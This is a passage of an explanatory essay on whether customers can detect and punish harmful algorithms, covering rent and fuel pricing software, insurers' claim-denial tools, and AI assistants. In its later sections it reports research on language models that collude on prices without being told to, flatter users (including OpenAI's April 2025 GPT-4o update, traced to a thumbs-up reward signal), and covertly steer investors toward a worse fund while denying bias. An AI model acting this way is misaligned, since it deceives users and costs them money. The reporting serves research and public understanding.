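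If Calder-Wang and Kim's $25 a month held for that whole period, tenants paid about $2,100 extra per apartment. The fund comes to about $86 per apartment before legal fees, or roughly 4 percent of that. The share would be smaller using the White House's estimate. If the software only helped landlords follow demand, the fund pays for harm that never occurred. A payment of this size is not much of a deterrent to a landlord who believes the software raised rents by anything like the published estimates.

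### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

The settlement restricts the use of competitors' private data. It would not cover separate programs that each learn from public prices. Economists have found that such programs can end up charging more than competing sellers normally would, even without being told to cooperate.

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) tested this in computer simulations. Two sellers offered similar products, and each let a simple learning program set its prices. Each program kept a score for every price it could choose, given the prices both sellers had charged in the previous period. It usually chose the price with the best score, occasionally tried another at random, and adjusted the score according to the profit that followed. The programs could not communicate, and neither was given information about how the market worked.

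In the main version, each unit cost 1 to make. Two competing sellers would normally charge about 1.47, and a single owner of both would charge about 1.92. The programs settled on prices in between, which earned them 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit a monopolist would have made. With three sellers the figure fell to 64 percent, and with four to 56 percent.

The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single period, to see what kept prices high. The other program responded by cutting its own price, and over the next few periods both returned to the old level. The first program lost more from the retaliation than it had gained from the cut. Customers rely on sellers competing for them with lower prices, and these programs had learned to make such price cuts unprofitable.

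Critics doubt that this would happen in real markets. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle down, and at one price change a minute, 500,000 periods take almost a year. Calvano and colleagues replied that a firm could train its program in a simulation before using it. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) examined how the programs worked and saw no immediate reason for alarm. Abada and Lambin (2023) argued that the programs may stop experimenting too early and reach high prices by accident, rather than learning to defend them. Customers pay the same price in either case, but the distinction matters to courts and to anyone trying to predict whether better programs would compete harder.

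The complaint about speed does not apply to more capable AI. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had large language models set prices in a similar simulated market. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied real prices at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. German stations must report every price change to a public authority, but nobody publishes a list of the stations that use the software. The researchers inferred which stations used it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as changing prices more often and responding faster to rivals.

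In the version circulated in 2020, stations that adopted the software raised their margins by about 9 percent on average, but stations with no competitor nearby did not raise theirs. If the software had simply been better at judging demand, those stations should have gained too. Where two stations competed, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, and rose by 28 percent if both did. The increase took about a year to appear, as one might expect if the programs were learning.

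The weakest point is that the researchers had to guess who had adopted the software, so some stations they counted as adopters may only have changed managers or pricing policy. They also could not see which program each station used. Two stations that bought software from the same supplier may be more like the landlords who used RealPage than like the independent programs Calvano and colleagues studied. Calder-Wang and Kim, who knew which software each building used, found signs of coordination only among users of the same program. They also note that simple rules that tie a seller's price to its rival's can raise prices without any learning.

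The German drivers had almost all the information and choice that Instacart's shoppers lacked. Apps showed them the current price at every station, the product was the same everywhere, and they could switch by driving a little further. But a station that cuts its price gains only the drivers who arrive before its rival matches the cut, and software can match it within minutes. Even drivers who always bought the cheapest petrol in town would have had no way of knowing that it was overpriced.

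## Did exposure change how health insurers use algorithms to deny care?

An insurer has to tell a patient when it refuses to pay for her care, whereas drivers can overpay for petrol without suspecting it. But she can't easily judge whether she needed the care, which makes the insurer's decision a credence good, and she can't see how far an algorithm influenced it. In 2023 journalists reported that large American insurers were relying on algorithms to refuse claims. Investigators have since published denial rates from before and after those reports, so it is possible to check whether the insurers changed.

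### Who chooses the insurer, and who pays it?

Medicare is the US government's health insurance program, mainly for people aged 65 and over. They can choose traditional Medicare, in which the government pays hospitals and doctors directly, or a private Medicare Advantage plan, in which the government pays an insurer a set amount for each member. The insurer must cover nearly everything that traditional Medicare covers. Within limits, it keeps more of the money if it spends less on care.

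Insurers control this spending mainly through *prior authorization*, a requirement that they approve a treatment before the patient receives it. It can prevent useless or harmful treatment. Traditional Medicare uses it for only a few services. In Medicare Advantage, however, 99 percent of members need it for at least some care, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF.

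The main dispute is over care after a hospital stay. A patient may go to a skilled nursing facility for nursing and therapy, to an inpatient rehabilitation facility for more intensive therapy, or to a long-term acute care hospital if she is still critically ill. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), traditional Medicare paid an average of about $14,650 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility in 2022, and about $1,907 for 30 days of nursing visits at home. An insurer paying similar rates would save more than $12,000 by sending the patient home. It could lose that saving if she got worse and returned to the hospital, so it has some reason to approve care she needs.

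Most people choose a plan before they know whether they will need this kind of care, because the need usually follows a fall or a stroke. UnitedHealthcare, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, had about 8 million members in 2022 and received about 273,000 requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, or about one for every 30 members. Most members could therefore be satisfied with their plan without knowing how it handles these requests.

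The insurer also doesn't necessarily lose money when a member leaves after a denial. It loses the government's payment for her but no longer pays for her care. The government pays more for sicker members, but a patient recovering from a stroke may still cost more than she brings in, which would make the margin *m* in the earlier formula negative. The people who learn most about an insurer's denials are therefore often those whose departure costs it least.

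The government pays most of the bill, but it can't easily take its business elsewhere because more than half of people on Medicare are now in private plans.

Most American workers with employer insurance have plans that their employer funds itself, with an insurer hired to process the claims. The employer is then the insurer's customer, and although it wants satisfied employees, it also pays for every claim the insurer approves. In October 2026 large employers sued UnitedHealth, accusing it of improperly approving claims. An insurer that wants to keep such customers has a reason to refuse more claims, and an employee who objects may have to change jobs to change insurer.

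### What nH Predict and PxDx do

UnitedHealth Group owns UnitedHealthcare and naviHealth, which manages care after hospital stays for UnitedHealthcare and several of its rivals. naviHealth's program nH Predict compares a patient with records of past patients and predicts how long she will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility. The Senate subcommittee obtained nH Predict's output for a patient who entered a facility on 3 June 2019, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth. The program predicted a stay of 16.6 days, and according to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth ended coverage on the 17th day.

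Such a prediction can be right on average but wrong for many patients. If similar patients stayed 16.6 days on average, some probably went home after a week and others stayed a month. The records also show how long people stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to stay.

Casey Ross and Bob Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT, wrote in March 2023 that insurers were using the program to decide when to stop paying. In November they reported that naviHealth employees had a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1 percent of the predicted length. On a stay of 16.6 days, 1 percent is about four hours. If the target applied to an employee's average, it would leave more room for exceptions, though she would still have to offset each one in other cases.

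UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It describes the program as a guide and says only doctors issue final denials. No published document proves that the program decided a case by itself, but several suggest ways software could influence the people who make the decisions.

According to notes in a January 2022 naviHealth presentation, a coordinator "completes nH Predict to determine optimal" placement while the patient is still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that the document was wrong if it implied that the program decided who was admitted.

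In early 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a different model, which sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that staff had to review. Handling time fell and the denial rate rose. According to the minutes of an internal meeting, denials rose because staff found contrary evidence that the original review had missed. The additional denials may therefore have been correct, and clinicians still made them. But software can change how many patients an insurer refuses even when a person makes every final decision.

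In December 2022, UnitedHealthcare employees discussed using machine learning to find cases that patients were likely to appeal. They said the aim was to avoid appeals by making the right decision early. This would help patients if the company used what it learned to correct its mistakes for everyone. But a company could also use such a model to treat patients well only when they were likely to complain. Patients who never appealed would then have no protection, and fewer complaints would reach the public. The subcommittee's documents record the discussion but don't show whether the company built the model.

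The other system in the 2023 reports, Cigna's PxDx, works on claims for treatment that patients have already had. It checks the patient's diagnosis against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna covers the procedure. If the diagnosis isn't on the list, a doctor can reject the claim. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors signed these rejections in batches without opening patients' files. Over two months in 2022 they rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple sorting tool rather than AI, that it speeds up payment, and that it can't deny anyone care because the patient has already been treated. The last point is true, but patients may still have to pay for the treatment themselves.

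PxDx may be the clearest case of a doctor's approval being a formality, but it is the harder of the two to follow up because figures on prior authorization don't cover claims made after treatment. Private employers' self-funded plans don't publish even those figures, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026).

### Did the algorithm cause the rise in denials?

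The Senate subcommittee's Democratic majority staff obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna. The table shows their denial rates for 2019 and 2022. The rates for June 2024 come from the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), who audits the department that runs Medicare.

| Insurer and type of care | 2019 | 2022 | June 2024 |
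|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare, skilled nursing | 1.4% | 12.6% | 12.9% |
| UnitedHealthcare, inpatient rehabilitation | 43.6% | 71.4% | 66% |
| UnitedHealthcare, long-term acute care | 53.7% | 83.7% | 71% |
| Humana, long-term acute care | 57.3% | 61.4% | 72% |
| CVS, long-term acute care | 61.7% | 72.5% | 80% |

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing rose ninefold between 2019 and 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed this care for it, while its overall denial rate rose only from 7.3 to 7.6 percent. Anyone who looked only at the overall rate, which insurers had to report, would have missed the increase in skilled nursing denials.

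It is less clear that nH Predict caused the rise. The denial rate for skilled nursing had already reached 4.1 percent in 2020, before UnitedHealthcare moved this work to naviHealth. Denials also rose steeply for rehabilitation and long-term acute care, and UnitedHealth has given a court sworn evidence that naviHealth does not use the program for either. STAT had reported that the program influenced admissions as well, but the patients suing UnitedHealth gave the court no evidence to contradict the company on this.

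Insurers can refuse more care with or without an algorithm. Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose by 54 percent between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions that stressed the hospitals' high cost to its reviewers. The subcommittee found no evidence of how much Humana used predictive software. CVS's denial rate for care after hospital stays was fairly stable, but it required prior authorization for 57.5 percent more requests for this care while its membership grew by about 40 percent.

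The incentive to refuse care was large. In October 2022, CVS estimated that automatically approving hospital and facility admissions would save it at most $13.3 million in staff costs, while 225,000 denials had saved it $2.5 billion in medical costs. These figures cover all of its insurance business, and some of the $2.5 billion would have paid for care that patients did not need. In March of that year, CVS had shelved a plan to require fewer prior authorizations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

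### Denials after the 2023 reports

By June 2024, UnitedHealthcare had faced 15 months of press coverage and seven months of litigation over nH Predict. Since January, a federal rule had also required insurers to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria where these were fully established. Yet UnitedHealthcare refused almost the same share of skilled nursing requests as in 2022. The company acknowledges using nH Predict for this kind of care.

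UnitedHealthcare did refuse fewer requests for the other two types of care. Its denial rate for long-term acute care fell from 83.7 to 71 percent, while the rates rose at Humana and CVS, which had attracted less attention. The fall could be a response to bad publicity. But UnitedHealthcare's rate had been far above its rivals' and might have fallen anyway, and a single month may not be typical of a year. Long-term acute care facilities also receive far fewer requests than nursing facilities do. With the same mix of requests as in 2022, UnitedHealthcare's June 2024 rates would give an overall denial rate of about 21.9 percent for care after hospital stays, compared with 22.7 percent in 2022.

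The American Hospital Association (2024) said in September 2024 that hospitals had seen little or no change since the federal rule. Hospitals gain when insurers approve more care, so they are not neutral, but UnitedHealthcare's figures for skilled nursing support their account.

The June 2024 figures can't show how insurers reacted to the Senate report, which came out four months later. In a July 2026 letter to UnitedHealthcare, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) placed the inspector general's data about a year and a half after the report, although a footnote gives the correct month. The senators also wrote that the disproportionate effect on care after hospital stays had "if anything, intensified", which does not fit UnitedHealthcare's lower rates for rehabilitation and long-term acute care.

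The senators added that the increase from 12.6 to 12.9 percent would mean thousands of additional denials a year. With the number of requests UnitedHealthcare received in 2022, it would mean about 800. Reaching the thousands would take many more requests, and most of the additional denials would then come from the growth in requests rather than the higher rate.

A more serious problem with this test is that these figures count only refusals to admit patients. The best-documented use of nH Predict is to predict how long an admitted patient will stay, and STAT's main charge was that insurers used the predictions to cut stays short. UnitedHealthcare could have stopped this practice in 2023, or doubled it, without changing its admission denial rate. In their July 2026 letter, the senators asked the company how often it ended coverage early, how long patients had stayed by then, and how many appealed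 successfully.

### Why successful appeals are not an error rate

In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million requests for prior authorization and fully or partly denied 4.1 million (7.7 percent). According to KFF, patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials (about 470,000), and insurers overturned 80.7 percent of those appealed (about 380,000).

The families suing UnitedHealth say that nH Predict has an error rate of 90 percent, because insurers or judges reverse more than 90 percent of the denials that patients appeal. But appealed denials are not a random sample, since doctors are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. Doctors may also win by supplying a document they left out the first time. In 2024 insurers reversed about 9 percent of all their denials. The other 91 percent include correct denials, denials that patients were too ill or discouraged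 to challenge, and perhaps some mistakes that insurers upheld.

Estimating the share of all denials that were wrong requires a random sample. For a 2022 report by HHS OIG, coding experts and doctors reviewed such a sample of 250 prior authorization denials from one week in June 2019. They found that 13 percent had met Medicare's coverage rules. With a sample of this size, the true figure could plausibly be several points higher or lower, but not close to 80 or 90 percent. The sample covered every kind of care, however, and the auditors found that wrongful denials were common in some areas, including facility stays after a hospital discharge.

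HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that 19 insurers denied 12 percent of skilled nursing admission requests in June 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 18 percent of the denials, and insurers reversed 95 percent of the appealed denials. UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7 percent of its own.

An insurer that reverses almost every denial patients appeal has probably refused many people care they were entitled to. But KFF offers another possible explanation for the reversals in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). If the insurer upholds a denial, the case goes automatically to an outside reviewer, and losing there lowers the insurer's score in Medicare's public star ratings. Insurers may therefore grant nearly every appeal, whether or not the denial was justified.

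This policy can save an insurer a lot of money if few people appeal. At the average rates for all 19 insurers, 100 denials lead to 18 appeals and 17 reversals, so 83 denials stand. If those 83 patients had nursing visits at home instead, the insurer would save about $1 million at the 2022 prices given earlier. The real saving may be smaller, since insurers negotiate their own prices and some patients will return to hospital.

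Insurers blame many denials on paperwork. AHIP, their main lobby group, told Healthcare Dive that doctors often submit incorrect information and that care after hospital stays varies widely in cost and quality. Missing documents surely explain some reversals. But the inspector general's companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, found that insurers reversed only 36 percent of appealed denials for long-term acute care and 43 percent for rehabilitation. Hospitals prepare the paperwork for all three types of care, so paperwork alone is unlikely to explain why the reversal rate for skilled nursing is so different.

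Insurers and their contractors also denied nursing home residents more often, refusing 40 percent of their requests for skilled care, compared with 11 percent for everyone else. The gap may have an innocent explanation, since these residents already receive some care and a nursing home earns more when a resident qualifies for skilled care. But many residents are also too frail to argue with an insurer or shop for another one.

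The inspector general's staff acknowledged that their data could not show which denials were wrong. They plan to review a sample of case files next, according to TechTarget. Even a successful appeal does not undo the delay from an initial denial, which averaged five to six days for care after a hospital stay. Many members pay a daily charge while they wait in hospital.

### What the insurers gave up

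Insurers responded to complaints about prior authorization in general. In 2022 Aetna stopped requiring prior approval for cataract surgery. In August 2023 UnitedHealthcare announced cuts that it said would remove nearly 20 percent of its prior authorizations. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, these and similar changes did not reduce the requirements for care after hospital stays.

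Ordinary market pressure would tend to produce this pattern. Many older people need cataract surgery, and they can plan it and warn their friends about an insurer that makes it difficult. A stroke patient who can't get into a rehabilitation facility has more at stake, but there are far fewer patients like her, and dropping the approval requirement for her care would cost the insurer much more.

In June 2025, six months after the murder of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive set off public anger about claim denials, a group of insurers pledged to require prior authorization for fewer services and to approve more requests immediately by 2027. The Better Medicare Alliance, which lobbies for Medicare Advantage, told Healthcare Dive that insurers had eliminated about 6.5 million prior authorizations since 2024, including more than 15 percent of those in Medicare Advantage. These figures are hard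 to reconcile, because 15 percent of Medicare Advantage's 2024 total would be nearly 8 million. The percentage may cover only some insurers.

The first figures for 2025 look worse than those for 2024, but they don't show that the pledge failed, because it came halfway through the year. In KFF's analysis, Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12 percent of standard requests and 10 percent of urgent ones, and overturned 67 percent of the standard denials that patients appealed. The analysis also covers only six large insurers, with 69 percent of members, and insurers may not all have counted appeals in the same way.

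The method of averaging also changed. Most insurers published percentages without the number of requests, so KFF weighted each insurer's rate by its number of members. In 2024 UnitedHealth received 1.0 request per member and refused 12.8 percent, while Humana received 2.2 per member and refused 5.8 percent. If the two had equal membership, they would together have refused 8.0 percent of all requests, but averaging their rates by membership gives 9.3 percent for the same decisions.

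The same example shows why a denial rate can be a poor measure of reform. UnitedHealth and Humana each refused about 13 requests per 100 members. If an insurer stops requiring approval for services it nearly always approves, its denial rate rises even though it refuses no more patients than before. UnitedHealth's 17 percent denial rate for standard requests in 2025 may partly reflect this, but it may also reflect more denials.

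The best way to judge the pledges would be to count denials of each kind of care each year. In 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs Medicare, began a voluntary pilot to collect this data. It expects to make reporting mandatory from 2027, but KFF warns that the results will take several years to appear. Until then, the industry can truthfully say that patients no longer need millions of approvals, but critics can reply that these may not be the ones that mattered.

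### Did members leave?

There is no sign that members left in large numbers. Medicare Advantage grew from 22 million members in 2019 to 33 million in 2024. The three companies the Senate investigated had 58 percent of members in 2023 and about 57 percent in 2025. UnitedHealth was still the largest insurer in 2025, with 10.3 million members, or 28.8 percent of the market. These figures would not show whether some people left UnitedHealth because of its denials while others joined for a low premium or dental coverage.

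Medicare Advantage members rarely change plans. An earlier KFF study found that only about 8 percent of those with drug coverage and no low-income subsidy chose to switch for 2017. Returning to traditional Medicare can be harder still. Most people in it want a supplementary policy to cover its gaps, but in most states insurers can reject applicants in poor health once an initial enrolment period has passed. A member who has just had a stroke may therefore find it hard to leave Medicare Advantage.

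She may also find the same contractor at her next insurer. naviHealth processed half of the skilled nursing requests in the inspector general's data, far more than UnitedHealth's share of members. It denied 14 percent of them, compared with 11 percent for insurers that reviewed requests themselves and 9 percent for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97 percent of naviHealth's denials on appeal. Rival insurers that hire the same contractor, like the landlords who shared RealPage's software, give a dissatisfied customer less reason to switch. Most patients have probably never heard of naviHealth, so they are unlikely to blame it.

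Hospitals are in a better position to retaliate than patients. They deal with the same insurers every day, so they notice patterns that a single patient would miss, and a patient waiting for a decision occupies a bed they could use. In a March 2024 survey cited by the Senate subcommittee, 19 percent of health systems had stopped accepting at least one Medicare Advantage plan in 2023, and 61 percent were planning or considering dropping all of them within two years. Denials may not explain all of this, since slow payment was also a common complaint and threatening to leave is a normal part of negotiating prices. Still, when a hospital drops a plan, its patients on that plan have a visible reason to switch, even if they have never had a request denied.

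### What a lawsuit could make UnitedHealth disclose

The families of Gene Lokken, a deceased UnitedHealthcare member, and other patients sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the companies used nH Predict in place of doctors to end coverage. The judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but he allowed the families to argue that UnitedHealthcare broke its contract. Its coverage documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions. The case therefore depends on whether the company kept this promise, which its customers had no way to check.

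UnitedHealth wanted the first stage of the case to cover only whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named patients' own cases. The court refused, so the families could also seek evidence about other members. The families then asked for company records that UnitedHealth did not want to give them, and the court ruled on those requests on 9 March 2026 in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* (2026).

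The court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over its policies for assessing skilled nursing claims since January 2017, two and a half years before it says it began using nH Predict, so that the families can compare its conduct before and after. UnitedHealth must also produce documents on how the program works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and how much the company expected to save by buying naviHealth. It must disclose how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations about patients' care. Those records could show whether employees had a 1 percent target and what happened to those who missed it.

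The court also ordered the company to hand over records from its internal AI review board and to name the board's members. But UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the program's source code, data or rules, or the medical guidelines behind it. The families may therefore learn how managers told staff to use the predictions without being able to test whether they were any good. UnitedHealth also does not have to disclose its overall profits or its internal investigations of other AI tools.

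These documents go to the families' lawyers, and the public will see only what later appears in court filings or at a trial. The court did not decide whether nH Predict made coverage decisions, a claim UnitedHealth called a "faulty premise", and left that question for a later stage. Between STAT's first report and the order, members had to choose a plan in three annual enrolment periods without knowing the answer.

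## Can users tell when an AI product serves them badly?

The families suing UnitedHealth are still trying to learn how far nH Predict affected their relatives' care. People who use an AI assistant such as ChatGPT are in a much better position, because they read every answer themselves and can try a rival a minute later. If customers can discipline any AI product, it should be this one, but users may not be able to judge the answers they read.

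### Which faults show

A user can judge some qualities of an assistant at once and others hardly ever.

| Quality | When a user can judge it | What she would need to judge it sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and tone | At once | Nothing |
| Code | Often within minutes, though a security flaw can stay hidden for years | A test of the code |
| Medical, legal, financial or voting advice | Late or never | An expert or an official source |
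| Flattery | At once if it is crude, rarely if it is mild | An opinion from somebody with no reason to please her |
| Bias towards a sponsor | Rarely | The assistant's instructions, or many other users' answers |
| Which model answered, and how much hidden work it did | Not from any single answer | Statistical tests or the provider's records |

A programmer who asks for code can run it. If it crashes, she knows straight away, and if a rival's code works, she has a reason to switch. Advice, such as the earlier answer about a tax rule, is usually a credence good.

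Voting questions show how little one user can learn about a chatbot's accuracy. In October 2026 the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on voting logistics, and 14 percent of their answers were wrong or out of date. The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. NPR reported the results in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website.

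Suppose a voter asks a chatbot three questions and checks every answer. A chatbot that is wrong one time in three will still get all three right 30 percent of the time, and one that is wrong one time in ten will do so 73 percent of the time, so she can't reliably tell from her own experience which kind she has. She probably won't check anyway, since she asked the chatbot to save herself the trouble. If it sends her to the wrong polling place, she will find out when she gets there. But if it wrongly tells her that she has missed the registration deadline, she may stay home and never learn of the mistake.

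Summaries hide errors in a similar way. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes a study in which chatbots summarised product reviews and changed the sentiment of the original in 26.5 percent of cases. Among 70 people, those who read summaries said they would buy the product 84 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for those who read the original reviews. The sample was small and nobody spent any money. Still, a reader can catch this kind of distortion only by reading the reviews, which the summary is meant to replace.

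### When users prefer the worse answer

*Sycophancy*, an AI model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is harder for customers to correct than a wrong date. Users are annoyed when they discover a wrong date, but they may like the assistant more for a flattering answer. In the earlier formula, *s*, the share of its margin that the firm loses, would then be negative.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common sycophancy is. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, 11 leading models sided with the poster in 51 percent of these cases.

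They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in such a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Those who talked to the flattering version rated themselves 25 percent more in the right than those who talked to the critical one, and were 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more, and rated themselves 13 percent more likely to use it again.

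Participants didn't seem to recognise the flattery. They described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair" about as often as other participants described the critical one that way. In one of the imagined-dispute experiments, people who thought an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who thought a human had, but it swayed them just as much.

The weakness of these experiments is the comparison chatbot. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in a preprint that it was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The participants had recalled ambiguous disputes, so some had probably behaved well and were scolded anyway. They might have preferred the other chatbot partly because they sensibly disliked an unfair one.

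*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) partly answers this objection. Its user studies compared an objective assistant with a baseline version and with mildly and strongly flattering ones. Participants rated the objective assistant the least respectful of the four (3.66, compared with 4.47 for the strongly flattering one) and trusted it about half a point less than the baseline. It was also more likely than the baseline to make them less confident in their opinions, which good advice sometimes should do. Despite the lower ratings, they talked to it for about as long as they talked to the other versions.

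People notice flattery when there is enough of it. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated replies to personal and work conflicts at five levels, from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". They could tell the levels apart, and they rated neutral or affirming replies above both critical and effusive ones. They usually didn't find the effusive replies any warmer. If real customers behave like this, they will punish companies whose assistants are either blunt or effusive. Competition would then push assistants towards mild, agreeable flattery, which Cheng and colleagues' results suggest can still do harm.

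### What customers made OpenAI change

Two episodes involving OpenAI's GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025, tested what customers will enforce. Customers got a flattering version of the model withdrawn within days, and they later made the company bring GPT-4o back.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the first episode happened. OpenAI trains a model by scoring its responses with several reward signals and adjusting it to write more responses like those that scored well. For an update in April 2025, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

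OpenAI then tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because users had responded well. The launch finished on Friday, 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and on Monday, amid a public backlash, it began to restore the previous version. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

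Users therefore helped cause the problem through their approval and helped end it by complaining. This is probably because a thumbs-up records one person's reaction to one answer, whereas after the launch a very large number of people could compare answers and see that the model was praising everyone. OpenAI withdrew the update in three days, which few companies in any industry do with a faulty product. But the backlash was against a crude version of the fault. Cheng and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, months before the update, and it was one of the 11 models that together sided with half of the people the forum had blamed. No comparable protest had forced OpenAI to withdraw that version.

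The second episode began on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users began protesting within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o. Some said they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. On 12 August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that GPT-4o was back, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025).

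Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 percent described relying on it for work. Many users also objected to losing the choice. One wrote that taking GPT-4o away without notice was "a huge blow to business". The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show the concerns of the most committed protesters rather than those of most users.

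Users can judge tone, familiarity and choice for themselves, and customers enforced their preferences on all three within a week. OpenAI regarded the change they opposed as partly a safety improvement. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) notes that the company had said GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o at avoiding "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". The protesters may have known their own interests better than OpenAI did, and someone whose creative business depended on GPT-4o had an ordinary reason to want it. But if a model does make some people unhealthily dependent, those people are the most likely to demand it back.

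OpenAI removed GPT-4o again on 13 February 2026, and this time it did not bring the model back. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated was about 100,000 people. The share was probably higher among paying subscribers, since OpenAI had restored the model for them. The company also said that the earlier complaints had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendlier style. By then most customers had the warmth they wanted, and too few still wanted GPT-4o itself to matter much to the company's revenue.

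### Chatbots with something to sell

Users at least enjoy flattery, but a company can also instruct a chatbot to serve someone else's interests, as the human sellers in Erlei's expert-services experiments did with their AI models. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested whether investors resist such a chatbot's advice when it is plainly bad for them.

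The experiment, run from the University of Bayreuth in Germany, had 3,700 participants in all. Each investor decided how much of an income of 100 units to put into a share index in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked it. One charged 2 units on every purchase and 9 percent of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3 percent.

Once she has chosen how much to invest each time, one fund is better whatever the index does. If she invests 100 units, the first fund leaves her with 98 × 0.91, or 89.2 percent of what she would have had without fees, and the second leaves her with 94 × 0.97, or 91.2 percent. If she invests 50, the first fund is better by the same two points. The second is better above about 67 units. An investor who picks the worse fund would find it very hard to notice, because she sees only her own result, and the index rises 30 percent or falls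 10 percent each period.

A random draw decided which fund each adviser promoted, so some investors got good advice and others bad. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, had instructions to steer undecided investors subtly and never admit that it favoured a fund. The table shows the percentage of investors who chose the better fund. Without advice, 64 percent did.

| Adviser | When it promoted the better fund | When it promoted the worse fund |
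|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Another participant, paid a commission | 80% | 49% |
| Professional financial adviser, paid a commission | 82% | 38% |

The chatbot therefore helped or harmed investors a great deal, depending on its instructions. Knowing something about investing protected them only partly. Among investors who put in 67 units or more, 88 percent chose correctly on their own, but only 48 percent did so after a chatbot had recommended the worse fund.

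Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that the bank's bonus depended on their choice, although they didn't know which fund would earn it. This made no significant difference to how many followed the advice. Greubel and colleagues did not ask investors directly whether they had noticed the steering, but they did ask how satisfied they were with the advice. Average satisfaction with the neutral chatbot was 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. A single customer can't do much with a difference of a third of a point, but a bank with thousands of ratings could spot it easily. Greubel and colleagues suggest that unusually low ratings should lead to an audit, though this would depend on the bank's willingness to investigate.

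Advertising is the most obvious way for such instructions to reach ordinary users. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) report in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* that major companies are experimenting with sponsored content in AI conversations, although the industry had earlier called advertising in chat "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". AI models are expensive to run and their use is growing faster than the revenue from them, so advertising is an attractive source of income. Readers can learn to skip the sponsored results on a search page, but this is harder in a conversation, where the same model answers the question, picks the products and describes them.

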